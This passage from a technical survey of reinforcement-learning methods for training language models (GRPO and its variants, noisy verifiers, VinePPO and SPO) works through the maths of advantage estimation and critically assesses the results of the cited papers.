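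*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling with groups of eight added over 25% to the time per step and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only worse ones to compare. DAPO's filter can't do this, because it keeps or discards whole groups. Either the implementation differed from DAPO's or something else caused the decline, so the result is weak evidence about dynamic sampling as DAPO defines it.

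### History-aware reweighting

Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), which changes the advantages and leaves the groups as they are.

1. The program keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's average success rate. After each batch it moves $C$ toward the share of correct responses in that batch, by a larger step when recent estimates have varied more.
2. It compares each group's average with the value of $C$ from before the batch. A prompt with $\hat p < C$ counts as hard and one with $\hat p > C$ as easy.
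3. It multiplies the advantage of each correct response by $\lambda e^{C - \hat p}$ and that of each incorrect response by $\lambda e^{\hat p - C}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant.

With $C = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1.3$, in a group with one correct response in eight, HA-DW raises the correct response's standardised advantage from 2.65 to 5.00 and shrinks each incorrect response's from −0.38 to −0.34. On easy prompts, it reduces the credit for correct responses and increases the penalty for the rare incorrect ones.

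This improved results consistently. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, after training on MATH with groups of eight.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 |

In five runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.2 points per benchmark and were larger than the variation between runs. HA-DW made responses slightly longer, but it still gained 1.5 points in a comparison with the same total number of generated tokens.

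There is reason to doubt that the gains come from removing the bias, because an exact correction would change the weights very little. If every response in a mixed group received its true advantage and the other groups still contributed zeros, the multiplier $a_+ - a_-$ would be 0.95 at a success rate of 10% and 0.99 at 50%. HA-DW changes the weights far more. With the settings above, it raises a prompt's weight relative to GRPO by about 70% at a success rate of 10% but only 32% at 50%. A prompt at 90% gets the same increase as one at 10%, because the larger penalty for rare mistakes outweighs the smaller credit for correct responses. HA-DW is therefore better understood as giving more weight to prompts whose success rates are far from the policy's average.

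Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 responses removes about 70% of the bias for a prompt with a 10% success rate, but it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by only 0.5 points, while HA-DW raised it by 2.2.

The constant $\lambda$ also had a surprisingly large effect. Average accuracy was 47.4 at $\lambda = 1$, 48.7 at 1.3 and 47.3 at 2. Since $\lambda$ multiplies every advantage equally, it can't correct a bias that depends on difficulty, and Adam should cancel most of its effect. So more than half of HA-DW's gain over GRPO depends on a setting the theory does not explain. A fixed threshold of 0.5 in place of the running estimate still gave 47.8, so the history accounts for less than half of the improvement.

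Yang and colleagues also tested HA-DW on top of DAPO, where it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 46.8 to 49.5. According to their listed settings, filtering was off in every run, including the DAPO runs, so these experiments do not show how HA-DW would interact with dynamic sampling.

### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Dynamic sampling discards useless groups only after the policy has generated their responses. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this wasted computation by using BERT, a language model much smaller than the policy, to predict the policy's success rate on each question from the question's text.

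DEPO filters nothing for the first 100 steps, while the predictor learns from the rewards that training produces anyway. Besides the success rate, the predictor learns to estimate how unlikely the question's wording is under the policy, and to rank harder questions below easier ones. After that, DEPO samples responses only for prompts with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and the predictor continues to learn from the results.

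The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after 1,000 steps with groups of eight, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9 | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8 | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4 | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter in place of dynamic sampling | 40.3 | 530 |

In the last row, DEPO's filter matched or slightly beat dynamic sampling with 41% fewer GPU hours. The comparison does not include DAPO without a filter, so it does not show how much either filter added to DAPO's other changes. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DEPO's lead over GRPO was 0.3 points on the same training data, 0.8 on an easier dataset and 1.5 on a harder one. This fits the idea behind the method, since a filter has less to remove when most prompts are of medium difficulty.

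Unlike dynamic sampling, DEPO changes the objective. A prompt with a 10% success rate yields a mixed group of eight more than half the time, but DEPO gives the prompt no weight if the prediction is accurate. The predictor receives no new results for the prompts it excludes. It can only detect that such a prompt has become easier by generalising from similar ones, so a mistaken exclusion may last.

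Training on very hard prompts requires some way to produce successes on them. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use hints to do this for agents. When most attempts at a task fail, a second model reads them along with a reference solution and writes a short instruction. The agent tries again with the instruction in its prompt, and the program discards the original group and applies GRPO to the new one. This improved average scores by 7% to 58% relative to GRPO on two agent benchmarks, even though the agent had no hints during testing. The new group belongs to a different, easier prompt, so the method depends on what the agent learns there carrying over to the original. Su and colleagues found that in 78% of the successful attempts they examined, the instruction strongly influenced only one of the agent's turns, so the agent could reuse its behaviour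 in the other turns without the instruction.

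## When a whole response gets the wrong sign

Errors in the group's average can change how strongly training pushes on a response. A large enough error could also reverse the push, making a better-than-expected response less probable or a worse-than-expected one more probable.

### What it takes to flip a sign

With exact 0/1 rewards, noise in the group average cannot give a response's advantage the wrong sign. In a group with both correct and incorrect responses, the average and the true success rate both lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a correct response's reward is above both and an incorrect one's is below both. Noise in the average therefore changes the sizes of the advantages but does not reverse their signs. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are all zero. Sign reversal is likewise impossible for any reward with only two values.

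Graded rewards remove this protection. Suppose the policy's expected reward on a prompt is 0.4 and a response scores 0.5, so its true advantage is +0.1. If the other three responses in its group score 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, the group's average is 0.55 and the estimated advantage is −0.05. If the 1.0 were another 0.4, the average would be 0.4 and the estimate would be correct.

A response gets a negative advantage whenever the average of the *other* responses exceeds its own reward. If $s$ is the standard deviation of rewards on the prompt, that average varies with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{G-1}$. When it is roughly normal, a response with true advantage $d$ gets the wrong sign with probability

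$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|\sqrt{G-1}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.25$, the response that scored 0.5 flips in 24% of groups of four, 14% of groups of eight and 6% of groups of sixteen.

The table averages this over all responses to a prompt with normally distributed rewards. The last column gives the flipped responses' share of the total absolute true advantage.

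| Group size | Responses with the wrong sign | Their share of all true advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 17% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 12% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 8% | 1.6% |

The estimated advantage often has the wrong sign even in groups of sixteen, but this mostly happens to responses that are close to average and should barely move the policy anyway.

A sign can also be wrong for reasons that a perfect baseline would not fix. The grader may misjudge the response, or the reward may include things other than correctness. (Single steps and tokens are a separate problem, since a good step can occur in a response that fails.)

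### Replacing the mean with the median

In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) attributes much of the accuracy that GRPO loses with small groups to sign flips, and proposes a baseline that outliers affect less. The method samples $G+1$ responses, subtracts the median reward from each reward, and divides by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). It then drops the median response, whose advantage is zero, leaving $G$ responses for the update. In the example above, the median of the four rewards is 0.45, so the response that scored 0.5 keeps its positive sign.

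Kim measured how often small groups give an advantage the wrong sign by sampling 128 responses to each of 250 prompts, in three combinations of model and dataset, and treating the sign computed from all 128 as correct. In random groups of two, four and eight drawn from these responses, wrong signs were most common in groups of two and four, and less common when the baseline was the median rather than the mean. Kim also trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with groups of eight while reversing the signs of randomly chosen advantages. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%, and reversing more lowered it further.

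The table gives test accuracy in percent after training with each baseline. The median runs sampled at least one extra response per prompt.

| Model and task | Mean, G = 2 | Median, G = 2 | Mean, G = 8 | Median, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 76.6 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
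| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, MATH | 78.8 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 72.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 77.0 |

The extra response does not seem to explain the gain. A control run on Qwen3-1.7B sampled it too but kept the mean, and scored only 79.7 at $G = 2$. (Kim lists the median result for this setting once as using three samples and once as using four.)

It is much less clear that the gain comes from fewer sign flips. Kim's accuracy reward for MATH is 2 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and with only two reward values, no sign can flip in a group that contains both. Flips would be possible if training also included the format reward of 1 that Kim describes. On GSM8K, the reward is 2 for an exact match, 1.5 for the right number in a different form, and 0 otherwise, so the sign can flip only for a response that scores 1.5.

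The measured flip rates may include ties. If a small group has identical rewards, every advantage is zero, which doesn't match the sign computed from 128 responses. Kim doesn't say whether such cases count as flips. If they do, much of the measured rate comes from the familiar problem of zero-variance groups. With two responses, the mean and median are the same, so the median's lower flip rate there must come from a detail of the measurement, such as an extra sample or a median function that returns the lower of the two middle values.

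Dividing by the median absolute deviation can make advantages extremely large. In an odd-sized group with two reward values, more than half the responses share the median reward, so the deviation is zero and the program divides by only the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a constant of $10^{-4}$, a lone correct response with reward 2 would get an advantage of 20,000 and outweigh everything else in the batch. Kim does not discuss this case. However, the median also helped when added to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide at all, so the gain does not depend on the scaling. For Qwen3-1.7B at $G = 2$, it raised accuracy from 79.2 to 85.4.

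Without scaling, using the median reward as the baseline changes how much weight each prompt gets. Suppose a prompt has three responses, each with a reward of 0 or 1. A correct response gets advantage 1 if both others are wrong and 0 otherwise, and an incorrect one gets −1 if both others are correct and 0 otherwise. The average update is then the true gradient multiplied by $(1-p)^2 + p^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. This multiplier is 0.91 at a success rate of 5% and 0.50 at 50%. With the mean as the baseline, it is two thirds at every success rate. The median therefore nearly doubles the weight of very hard and very easy prompts relative to medium ones, which could affect accuracy without correcting any signs.

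The injected flips are also a poor model of natural ones. Random reversal affects large advantages as often as small ones, and reversing 5% of the signs cuts the expected update by 10%. It also leaves the group's advantages with a nonzero sum, so the probabilities of all the responses in a group can rise or fall together. Natural flips come from noise in the group mean, which has none of these effects. The experiment confirms that corrupted advantages harm training, but it provides little evidence of how much harm flips near the average do.

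A median baseline should help most with graded rewards, but it can also introduce errors there that more samples will not fix. If a policy scores 0.2 on 60% of its responses, 0.3 on 20% and 1.0 on 20%, its expected reward is 0.38 but its median is 0.2. A response that scores 0.3 is worse than expected, yet it gets a positive advantage in any large group. Kim ran a comparison with a reward that combines accuracy and format, but its numbers are placeholders, according to the caption.

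### Whether wrong signs matter if the average is right

A gradient estimate can be unbiased even when many of the advantages in it have the wrong sign. In the two-response example with a success rate of 25%, a baseline of −1 gave the wrong response a positive advantage every time, and the estimate still averaged to the true gradient. The right response got a larger positive advantage, and because probabilities sum to 1, the larger increase for the right response lowered the probability of the wrong one. But the variance was 12 times as high as with a baseline of 0.25.

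The same reasoning applies to sign flips caused by a noisy group mean. Over many groups, the leave-one-out advantage of the response that scored 0.5 averages exactly +0.1, whatever its sign in any one group. The flips come from the baseline noise already included in the error formula, so they are not an additional error. Baseline noise accounts for about half of the sampling noise at $G = 2$ and an eighth at $G = 8$.

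This defence holds only if the update is proportional to the centred advantage, and dividing by the standard deviation breaks that condition. Suppose a policy scores 0.4 on 80% of its responses and 0 on nearly all the rest, so its expected reward is 0.32. Occasionally it produces a response that scores 0.35. In a group of two, that response's leave-one-out advantage is −0.05 80% of the time and +0.35 otherwise, and the average is +0.03, which is correct. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these values into −1 and +1, and the average becomes −0.6. The sign is now wrong on average, so sampling more groups of two would not correct it.

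Clipping also weakens the defence that a sign flip near the average has a proportionately small effect. When training reuses a batch many times, a token with an advantage of −0.05 can eventually reach the same clipping limit as one with an advantage of −2. However, clipping rarely took effect in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs.

The third weakness is that training never averages over many groups from a fixed policy. Each update changes what the policy will sample next, so after a large step in the wrong direction, the policy may rarely sample the responses that would have corrected it. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier theory to argue that a baseline matters mainly because it controls how aggressive the updates are, and that overestimated advantages do more harm than underestimated ones. That is plausible for small batches and high learning rates. For graded rewards,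 though, dividing by the standard deviation is the more serious problem, and a developer can leave that step out.

### Errors in a judge's score

When a language model grades the responses, the score itself contains error. Let the judge report $r_i + \xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. After centring, the advantage contains the error $\xi_i - \bar\xi$, where $\bar\xi$ is the group's average error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, show that its variance is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/G)$. For a response whose true reward is one standard deviation $s$ from its group's true mean, the probability of a correct sign is therefore

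$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s/\sigma}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right).$$

If the errors vary as much as the true rewards do, this gives 86% for groups of eight.

The formula gives an even higher probability for smaller groups, reaching 92% at $G = 2$, because a response's own error is part of the group's average and partly cancels. But this compares the response with the true mean of the responses that happen to be in its group. Compared with the policy's expected reward, the sign also depends on how good the other responses are. The observed sign is positive when the response's score exceeds the average of the others' scores, so for a true advantage $d$ the probability of a correct sign becomes

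$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (\sigma^2+s^2)/(G-1)}}\right).$$

A larger group shrinks the second term in the square root but does not change $\sigma^2$, the error in the response's own score. The table gives the probability for a response one standard deviation from the expected reward, with $\sigma = s$ for a single score.

| Group size | One score per response | Average of four independent scores |
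|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 79% |
| 8 | 81% | 94% |
| 64 | 84% | 97% |
| No limit | 84% | 98% |

Scoring eight responses four times each takes half as many judge calls as scoring 64 responses once, and gets more signs right. Responses closer to the average get the wrong sign more often. With one score per response and normally distributed rewards and errors, a quarter of all responses would get the wrong sign even if the group were infinitely large.

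Averaging removes only errors that differ between calls. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on travel plans for several people with conflicting wishes. They wrote 55 variants of each plan that changed the wording, order or formatting but not the content. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores when it saw the same text again, so averaging repeated calls would not have reduced its error. But across the variants, the variance of its scores on a ten-point scale reached 1.72 for one category of plans. Some of this variance came from the judge changing how much weight it gave each person, and Zheng and colleagues propose fixing those weights before scoring.

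### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier that marks answers right or wrong can make two kinds of error. It accepts a share $\alpha$ of incorrect responses and rejects a share $\beta$ of correct ones. In a mixed group, a wrongly accepted response gets a positive advantage and a wrongly rejected one gets a negative advantage. The average reward is $1 - \beta$ for correct responses and $\alpha$ for incorrect ones. The difference between them is

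$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta.$$

The expected reward is now $\alpha + Jp$, so its gradient is $J$ times the gradient of the success rate. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that such errors shrink the average update by exactly this factor when the advantages are only centred.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the average update keeps 70% of its size at any success rate. But on a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time, 86% of the accepted responses are incorrect and so get the wrong sign. The average update still points in the right direction because the verifier rejects 90% of incorrect responses and only 20% of correct ones, but the useful signal is small compared with the noise.

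Because the program divides by the standard deviation, reward errors shrink the update more on hard prompts. False acceptances increase the spread of rewards on those prompts, so the divisor is larger. With the same error rates, the update keeps 70% of its noise-free size at a success rate of 50% but only 31% at a success rate of 2%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same factor $J$ and study its effect over the course of training. The policy improves if $J$ is positive and shows no systematic change if $J$ is zero. If $J$ is negative, incorrect responses are more likely to pass than correct ones, so training favours the incorrect responses. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code with artificial reward errors, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

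Rad and colleagues also conclude that, as long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise makes the final policy worse. The two results rest on different assumptions. El Mansouri and colleagues include a penalty of fixed strength for drifting from the reference model, and noise weakens the reward signal relative to that penalty. Rad and colleagues leave the penalty out of this analysis and allow unlimited training. Real runs are finite, so slower learning usually means lower final accuracy, with or without the penalty.

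In both analyses, all incorrect responses to a prompt also have the same chance of being accepted. If a judge reliably accepts incorrect responses that contain some persuasive phrase, those responses get a high reward, and training will favour them however accurate the judge is on average.

El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards with estimated error rates:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta},$$

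where $\tilde r$ is the verifier's 0 or 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct responses then average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. To estimate the rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers, and counted the verifier's mistakes. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent with artificial errors and centred advantages. Without errors, the Qwen model reached 74.3 and the Llama model 65.7.

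| $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

After centring, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, so it does not fix any wrong signs. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, which made the multiplier the same everywhere. The correction's main effect should therefore be to strengthen the reward relative to the drift penalty. This would explain why Llama did better in three rows with the correction than with perfect rewards. A run with perfect rewards and the same multiplier would show how much of the gain has to do with noise.

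El Mansouri and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier, so for standard GRPO they also replace the denominator with an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. With a learned reward model, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 76.5 to 79.1. Correcting the rewards without changing the denominator should produce the same advantages as no correction, but it scored 72.8. If the code works as they describe, the 3.7-point difference between these two equivalent methods is larger than the reported gain of 2.6 points.

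### Rewards that disagree with correctness

A correct response can also get a negative advantage when the grader makes no mistakes. In *GDEPO* (2026), Yan, Guo and colleagues train a model to write proofs that a program can check. Their combined reward adds three equally weighted parts: +1 or −1 for correctness, and scores between −1 and 1 for brevity and for avoiding repetition. A long, repetitive but correct proof might score $1 - 0.8 - 0.6 = -0.4$, while a short incorrect one scores $-1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.8$. Training then favours the incorrect proof because its reward is higher, and sampling a larger group would only make this more certain.

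If correctness has enough weight, every correct proof scores higher than every incorrect one, but a correct proof can still score below the group's average. For example, if two correct proofs score 2.0 and 1.0 and two incorrect ones score 0.9 each, the average is 1.2, so the second correct proof falls below it. The correct proofs average 1.5, which contradicts Yan and colleagues' claim that a correct response can fall below the group's average only if the correct responses have a lower average than the whole group. Whether a below-average score for a correct proof is a problem depends on whether the developer wants to rank correct proofs by brevity.

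To remedy this, they let the verifier determine the sign and the other rewards determine the size. They rescale the auxiliary score within the group to a number $S$ between 0 and 1, then give a correct proof $+S$ and an incorrect one $-(1-S)$. A correct proof therefore gets zero if it has the worst auxiliary score in its group. Above a chosen pass rate, the method switches to ordinary group-relative advantages, which in the published formula depend only on the auxiliary rewards.

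The table compares the rewards on three sets of problems, for the same 8-billion-parameter prover.

| Reward and advantage | MiniF2F (%) | MathOlympiadBench, solved of 360 | PutnamBench, solved of 644 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8 | 61 | 27 |
| GRPO, combined reward | 83.2 | 59 | 24 |
| Verifier sets the sign | 85.3 | 62 | 31 |

Both versions with the combined reward roughly halved the average response length on MathOlympiadBench, from 28,700 tokens to about 15,000. So the sign rule kept most of the reduction in length without the loss in correctness. But the differences in correctness are small, and the version with the sign rule was trained on a set with more hard problems. The sign rule also penalises all the responses in an all-wrong group, which may have helped for other reasons.

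Garg and colleagues object to the opposite case, in which an incorrect response gets a positive advantage because the rest of its group was worse. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two answers was correct, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. In one early batch, 18% of the responses had a wrong verdict and a positive advantage. If the policy's expected reward is −1.5, a response with a reward of −1 is better than expected, so its positive advantage is correct by the usual definition. Their objection is therefore to the reward scale, under which a wrong verdict can be reinforced for being less bad than the others.

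CoRPO uses the group's average reward or a fixed correctness threshold as the baseline, whichever is higher. With the threshold at 0, a group with rewards of −1, −1, −2 and −2 gets those same numbers as advantages, where GRPO would give the first two +0.5. On a prompt so hard that the average never exceeds 0, the baseline is constant and the estimate is unbiased. Despite the changed signs, the average update still favours −1 over −2, just as it does under GRPO. Individual updates are noisier, however, and lower the probability of every sampled response, which leaves more probability for responses the policy didn't sample.

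With CoRPO, models trained to judge code scored 65.5% on code, 1.6 points lower than with GRPO, and 61.7% on mathematics, 1.5 points higher. Models trained on mathematics scored 1.5 points lower on mathematics with CoRPO than with GRPO, and only 0.2 points higher on code. This is weak evidence that CoRPO generalises better, and in both cases models trained with it did worse on the task they were trained for.

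### Correct answers reached by guessing

Wang and colleagues call the credit that GRPO gives to lucky guesses a spurious advantage. If the policy reasons its way to the answer with probability $p_r$ and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $p_g$, its success rate is

$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g.$$

On a question with four options, sixteen random guesses yield four correct responses on average. Guessing can also work on free-form problems. Wang and colleagues consider the answers to about 56% of the MATH training problems guessable, such as those that are small whole numbers, and a policy that always answered "2" would get 2.7% of the problems right.

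A lucky guess gets a positive advantage, but guesses on average do not. On a four-option question, three guesses in four are wrong and get a negative advantage. With centred advantages, a guess averages $p_g - p$. In the formula above, $p$ is never lower than $p_g$, so this average is never positive, and it is negative if the policy can reason at all. A small group makes the comparison noisier but doesn't systematically reward guessing.

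Their proposed estimator, SignBalance, gives every correct response a constant advantage $c$ and every incorrect one $-c\,n_+/n_-$. Both are the GRPO advantages multiplied by $c\sqrt{n_+/n_-}$, so for a single prompt the update keeps its direction and changes only in size. SignBalance therefore gives a correct guess the same advantage as a correct derivation. For large groups, it weights the gradient of a prompt's success rate by $1/(1-p)$, which gives a prompt with a 95% success rate 19 times the weight of one with a 5% success rate. Guessable answers are more common among the easy MATH problems (69% at the lowest difficulty level and 46% at the highest), so SignBalance may even shift weight toward problems with guessable answers.

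A 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics benchmarks when trained with SignBalance, compared with 34.2% with GRPO. It made large gains on multiple-choice tests such as AQuA (29.5% to 35.4%) but did worse on MATH-500 (56.6% to 53.6%). At 3 billion parameters, the average rose from 42.8% to 43.8%. The change in prompt weights is a simpler explanation for these results than the removal of credit for guesses, since guesses still receive credit in every group that contains one.

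## Crediting parts of a response by sampling continuations

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so even when the advantage has the right sign for the response as a whole, it may have the wrong sign for some of the steps.

### The final reward as a single sample

A token's true advantage depends on the value just after it. GRPO replaces that value with the reward of a single continuation, the one the policy wrote. That reward is right on average but very noisy. A 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the prefix has an even chance of success, but most steps change the value by much less.

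Suppose the problem is to find the product of two numbers whose sum is 20 and whose difference is 6. The policy solves it half the time, and one response goes as follows:

1. It writes $a + b = 20$ and $a - b = 6$.
2. It adds the equations and gets $a = 13$.
3. It computes $b = 20 - 13 = 6$, which is a mistake.
4. It multiplies 13 by 6 and answers 78.

| Step | Value before | Value after | True advantage | Shared advantage |
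|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| 3 (mistake) | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

The first two steps are good, but training penalizes them as much as the mistake. The value after the mistake is 0.10 because the policy sometimes checks its work. If it had recomputed 13 + 6 as 19 and corrected the answer to 91, all four steps, including the mistake, would have received +0.50.

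With these values, the shared advantage has the wrong sign for the second step 20% of the time, for the first step 40% of the time, and for the mistake 10% of the time. For the second step, it averages $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = +0.30$. This exceeds the step's true advantage by 0.10, which is the progress made in the first step. The excess is the same whatever the policy writes second, so it drops out of the average update like any other baseline. The gradient is unbiased, but it takes many responses for the updates to reliably favor the good steps.

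### Estimating the value of a prefix

The remedy is to sample more than one continuation. A program can feed the prompt and any prefix back to the policy and ask for a new ending, whereas most other reinforcement learning environments can't return to an intermediate state. The procedure has five stages:

1. The policy writes a response, and the program divides it into steps.
2. At the prompt and at the end of each step except the last, the policy samples $K$ continuations.
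3. The grader scores them, and their average reward is the Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value.
4. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. For the last step, the response's actual reward replaces the first term.
5. Every token in the step gets that advantage.

For the response above, eight continuations per prefix might give these results:

| Step | Correct before | Correct after | Estimated advantage | True advantage |
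|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | +0.125 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | +0.125 | +0.20 |
| 3 (mistake) | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | −0.625 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 1 of 8 | reward 0 | −0.125 | −0.10 |

The estimates single out the third step and are positive for the first two, even though the response failed. They required 32 extra samples for one response, although the eight drawn from the prompt can be reused for every response in the group. A different set of samples could easily have made the first step's estimate negative, because its true advantage is small compared with the noise in eight rewards.

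### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) replaces PPO's critic with this procedure, branching at every reasoning step. On GSM8K, each line is a step. On MATH, the program splits solutions at line breaks and at punctuation outside formulas, then tries to divide any step longer than 100 characters. By default, VinePPO samples $K = 9$ continuations at each branching point. It uses them only to estimate values and doesn't train on them. The gradient is unbiased for any $K$, and a larger $K$ reduces its variance.

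Some of the resulting advantages are easy to interpret. In one problem, $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$, and the task was to find $g(4)$. A step toward finding $f(4)$, instead of the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, received −0.6. In another solution, two routine steps in adding fractions received −0.3 and +0.4. Neither step was a real mistake or insight, so sampling noise may explain much of both values.

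To measure the critic's accuracy, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations at each step and treated their average reward as the true value. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of this value started low and rose to 65% during training. For VinePPO's estimates, the share was 70% to 90% throughout. (With nine continuations, an estimate can't be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most prefixes must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1.)

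The critic did worse at comparing steps. Given five possible next steps from the same prefix, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training, while VinePPO's estimates usually identified it. The critic's error also grew toward the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank. The critic still scored well on a standard measure, with its predictions explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in true values. A critic can score well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't identify which steps are good.

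VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both datasets, with both RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO reached 42.8% with DeepSeekMath 7B. With RhoMath 1.1B, accuracy on MATH also rose as the number of continuations, $K$, increased from 1 to 3 to 9, and the runs with more continuations learned faster even when measured by elapsed time.

The table gives the cost on MATH relative to PPO.

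| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9× | 2.8× |
| Reduction in time to reach it | 3.0× | 1.51× |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller one, the average step times imply a time saving of about 1.9 times, so the reported 3.0 may be too high. VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of memory that the critic and its optimiser need for a 7-billion-parameter model.

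The comparison with RLOO and GRPO is less even. All methods trained on 64 responses per question over the whole run, but VinePPO also sampled continuations. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about eight steps for a MATH solution, which would mean about 72 extra samples for every response. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GRPO would have matched VinePPO if it had used a much larger group or many more prompts.

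VinePPO changes two parts of PPO's advantage estimate, though Kazemnejad and colleagues say that the methods differ only in how they estimate values, and that comparing them therefore isolates the effect of better credit assignment. The PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so each advantage was the response's final reward minus the critic's prediction. VinePPO replaces the prediction with a more accurate baseline and the final reward with an average over nine continuations. At $\lambda = 1$ a poor critic adds noise but no bias, so much of the gain could come from the second change.

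Later results are mixed. Guo and colleagues matched VinePPO's accuracy on MATH with far fewer branching points. In *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that step-level estimates from eight continuations often had the wrong sign early in a response and did worse than ordinary GRPO. They combined the estimates with group-relative advantages, whereas VinePPO takes differences within a response, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

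### Branching only at segment boundaries

Segment policy optimization (SPO) reduces computation by estimating values at fewer points. (An unrelated method, single-stream policy optimization, has the same initials.) SPO-chain, its version for short solutions, counts the tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9 and ends a segment after every fifth one. It skips the other tokens because the value can hardly change where the next token was almost certain. In one example, the policy should have multiplied 24 trees by $300 but wrote 600 instead of 24, and the 6 was one of the tokens with a probability below 0.9.

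SPO-chain samples nine continuations at each segment boundary and then discards them. On GSM8K, it averages fewer than three segments per response, so each response requires fewer than 27 extra samples on average. It also applies a probability mask so that only the uncertain tokens in a segment receive that segment's advantage.

The table gives test accuracy on GSM8K in percent for RhoMath 1.1B.

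| Method | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The headline gain over GRPO is 11 points, but much of it comes from the mask. The extra sampling adds 3.1 points when both methods use the mask and 9.3 points when neither does. The mask requires no continuations, so a developer could try it first.

SPO-chain also beat VinePPO on GSM8K with less sampling time, and beat GRPO in the same elapsed time. Ending a segment after every second uncertain token worked only slightly better than after every fifth, but ending one after every hundredth did much worse. This suggests that a few well-placed boundaries provide most of the benefit, at least on short solutions.

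### Sharing prefixes in a tree

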